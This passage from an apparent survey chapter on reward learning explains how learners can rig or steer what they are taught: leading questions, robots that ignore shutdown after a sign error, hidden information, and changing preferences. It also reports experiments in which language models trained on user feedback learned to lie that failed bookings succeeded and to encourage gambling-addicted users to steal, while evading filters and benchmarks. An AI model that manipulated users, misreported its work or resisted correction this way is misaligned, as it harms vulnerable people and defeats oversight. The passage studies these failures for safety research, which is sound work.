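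The bound gets looser as the person's least common choice gets rarer. The observer also has to know β, and the person has to keep making mistakes at the same rate after learning what each option is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the observer can also predict a Boltzmann person's probability of choosing each option with an error of order √T. They also leave open how much more an observer could learn by influencing what the person tries, as Chan and colleagues' robot does.

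## Learners that steer what they are taught

Chan and colleagues' robot influences what its owner learns about tea and coffee, and the owner benefits. A learner with this influence can also affect what people tell it about the reward. The route it takes determines which corrections it receives, and the way it words a question can determine the answer. A program trained on a fixed dataset can't do this because its data are set before training starts.

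### A leading question

Suppose the coffee robot doesn't know whether its owner wants coffee or tea this morning, and considers them equally likely. Coffee is worth 10 to an owner who wants coffee, tea is worth 6 to an owner who wants tea, and the wrong drink is worth 0. The robot can ask "Coffee or tea?" and get an honest answer. It can also ask "Coffee, as usual?", but the owner always says yes to that out of politeness.

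| Question | Apparent reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 8 |
| Leading | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

A robot will ask the leading question if it adopts the owner's answer as its goal and plans to score as high as possible on whatever goal it ends up with. It expects to score 10 instead of 8, but the owner gets 5 instead of 8.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

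Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of this problem. They define a learning process as a rule that turns the full history of an episode, h, into probabilities for each reward function R. The learner then picks the policy π that maximizes

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

where the first sum covers all histories and the second all rewards. The history appears twice after P(h | π), because it determines both which reward the learner adopts and how well the learner scores on it. A policy can therefore raise V by leading to an easier reward.

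A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner will end up with,

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example, the honest question leads on average to half the coffee reward plus half the tea reward, while the leading question leads to the coffee reward alone, so the process is riggable.

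A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, μ, that the learner can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal.

- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
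- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent they ask, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child is really choosing a goal.

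Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every complete history and so has the same best policies. The construction may need strange rewards. In the second case above, if both parents would say "banker", the constructed reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

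An unriggable process can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But a program that makes the swap is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

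### Worse by every candidate reward

A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose a policy that is worse whichever reward is correct. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker reward is 10 and the doctor reward is 1, but asking the mother lowers the total by 1 under either reward.

| | By the banker reward | By the doctor reward | By the reward the child adopts |
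|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both rewards. The child still asks the mother, because maximizing V means comparing the 9 with the 1 in the last column.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards makes the best policy sacrifice reward like this. So a riggable process may look harmless with its current rewards but fail with others.

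In a test of the career example, the learner moved around a grid of 12 squares, where it could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) and lost 0.1 per move. When the learner knew the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to hear the answer before taking the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, which scored 4.9 under its own uncertain reward but −0.1 under the doctor reward.

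They propose basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, designers could tell a learner to maximize the reward that someone would have written on a note in an hour's time if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still write its own note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been on the other note. In the test where both parents would have said "doctor", a learner with this kind of goal went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

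The remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But people want to be able to correct a learner precisely because they can't decide everything in advance.

### Why a correct Bayesian learner does not steer

The coffee robot can avoid the problem by treating the owner's answer as evidence about a fixed θ instead of as its goal. If it knows that the owner always says yes to the leading question, then

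P(coffee | yes) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The answer changes nothing, so the robot would then serve coffee for an expected reward of 5, since tea would give only 3. The honest question gives an expected reward of 8, so the robot asks it instead.

The same reasoning covers any question a correct Bayesian learner could ask, because

Σ P(answer | question) P(θ | answer, question) = P(θ), summed over possible answers

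Averaged over the possible answers to a question, the learner's posterior equals its prior. The learner may therefore expect a question to make it more certain, but not to shift its beliefs toward a particular reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about learners of this type, which include the robot in an assistance game. It shows that such a learner has no reason to influence the teacher's data except to make the data more informative about the reward. This result assumes that the data don't directly affect the world or the reward, and reveal nothing about how the world works. Even then, the learner might get its information in ways people dislike, such as forceful interrogation.

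### When the learner has the wrong model

The calculation above works only if the robot knows how the owner answers questions. Suppose its designer wrongly assumed that people answer leading questions as honestly as open ones. The robot expects 8 from either question. If the leading one is slightly quicker, and the time saved is worth 0.1, the robot will ask it, expecting 8.1 but earning 5.1. It steers the owner even though it has no preference for hearing "coffee".

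The incentive can return if the robot learns to predict people's answers but doesn't change how it interprets them. After enough mornings, it may predict that the leading question always gets a yes, while still treating a yes as proof that the owner wants coffee. The two conflict, so the posterior no longer averages out to the prior, and the robot again compares 10 with 8.

Designers could easily build such a robot. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify how answers depend on θ, because a learner never observes θ and so can't learn this from data. Designers usually choose the Boltzmann formula, which doesn't describe answers that the learner has tampered with. The default-policy approach avoids this problem if people set and update rewards in a stable way that the learner can discover from experience. But such a learner may ignore a real correction that people would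 not have made under the default policy.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the reward model can remove a robot's reason to defer. In one of its games, a human recommends actions and the robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot then expects at least 2 from the risky plan whatever θ is, so it always chooses that plan, regardless of what the human recommends. If θ is 1, the true result is −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human has no strategy with a positive average.

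Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain more by continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can recommend the safe plan, shut down any robot that takes the risky one, and earn 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path where the command isn't available, it will take that path. The designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then even a robot without the error would shut down and do nothing useful. If they instead set the reward to exactly what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the command brings a tiny loss or gain.

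This doesn't contradict the theorems about the off-switch game and obedience, which assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. With a sign error, more evidence may not bring the robot closer to the truth. Milli and colleagues' safeguard, in which the robot first obeys and checks how well its model explains the orders, can also miss errors. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the human choose "the action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then takes over and performs the bad action.

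### Replies to the wrong-model objection

Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior or the reward is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't give a design.

In a later paper, *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an assistance-game learner shuts down whenever it should. The learner must know what the human values and what the human has observed, and it must control whether it shuts down. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

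But a learner can shut down at the right times and still manipulate its user. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that first manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If it has correctly worked out the user's values, it still stops exactly when it should. The user gets a good result without any control, but if they want the chatbot to obey them, the result is worse than if it had shut down.

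They therefore propose maximizing reward under three constraints:

- The system always shuts down when the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse.
- Shutting it down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral baseline, on average, so the system can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

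Carey and Everitt prove that any policy that meets all three constraints has a non-negative expected value for the human. But the last two constraints refer to the human's true values, and a designer who could write those down would have much less need for a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They leave open whether these are accurate enough. The constraints also permit some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

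### Hidden information and changing preferences

A learner can steer what it is taught even when it has the right model and shares the human's reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may do best by hiding information from the person it is helping.

One reason for a robot to hide information from a person is to learn what they like. Suppose the person is choosing between a carton of oat milk and a carton of dairy milk, and can see that one is sour. They will pick the other, whichever kind they prefer. If the robot hides which one is sour, their choice reveals their preference. Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the person acts optimally or can tell the robot what they want.

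Another reason is that a Boltzmann human may choose better with less information. Say the first of two drinks is better by either 3 or 7, with equal probability, and β = 1. An owner who knows the exact difference picks the wrong drink 4.7% of the time when it is 3 and 0.1% of the time when it is 7, for an average loss of 0.07. An owner who knows only that the average difference is 5 picks the wrong drink 0.7% of the time, for an average loss of 0.03. A robot that relies on the Boltzmann formula would therefore hide the exact difference, even from an owner who actually chooses better when told it.

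The Bayesian argument also assumes that θ never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans over more than two steps. An AI that uses only his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one.

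Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. No method of inferring θ can solve this problem, because people first have to decide which of someone's preferences should count.

### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate the people who rate them. Their models had no explicit beliefs about θ. Training made highly rated behaviour more common, which is enough to produce steering if steering raises ratings.

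They began with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, and the model was updated on both. There were four settings:

- In therapy talk, users described problems such as drinking or gambling.
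- In booking assistance, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this.
- In action advice, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In political questions, users' wording revealed their views.

When all users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, the models learned such behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to steal medication and sell it.

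Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model could read notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as easily influenced by the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Rarity offers so little protection because the model can respond to cues about each user. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. The reply then raises the expected rating whenever the user is more than two-thirds likely to be gameable, and a clear cue can push the probability above that threshold however few such users there are. The cue doesn't have to mention gullibility. In a test where half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue, the model learned to target users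 even faster. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

### Which safeguards helped

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into the training, but this reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It also improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

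They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though its instructions included the fact that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

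Standard tests often missed the problem. Training on user feedback often left scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. General benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Developers would do better to inspect conversations like those in training, though the filter's failures suggest that an automated judge would miss some of the harm.

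All the users were simulated, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in deployed products. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) involves real people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what people believe and do, but does not examine how models learn them from feedback.

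### Do larger models resist better?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest.

Larger models learned less targeted harm in therapy talk (correlation with size −0.84) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only when they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user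 is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's need for approval.

The protection in therapy talk came from safety training, not from size alone. Two seven-billion-parameter models without that training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a much larger pool, so one rare harmful reply could influence training.

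It was hard to tell in advance which models would go wrong. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict targeted harm. A sycophancy test predicted it well in action advice, but not in therapy talk. The models' behaviour before training did not predict it any better. Before training in therapy talk, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated both groups of users equally well. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model treated gameable users worse than even the two Qwen models smaller than it did.
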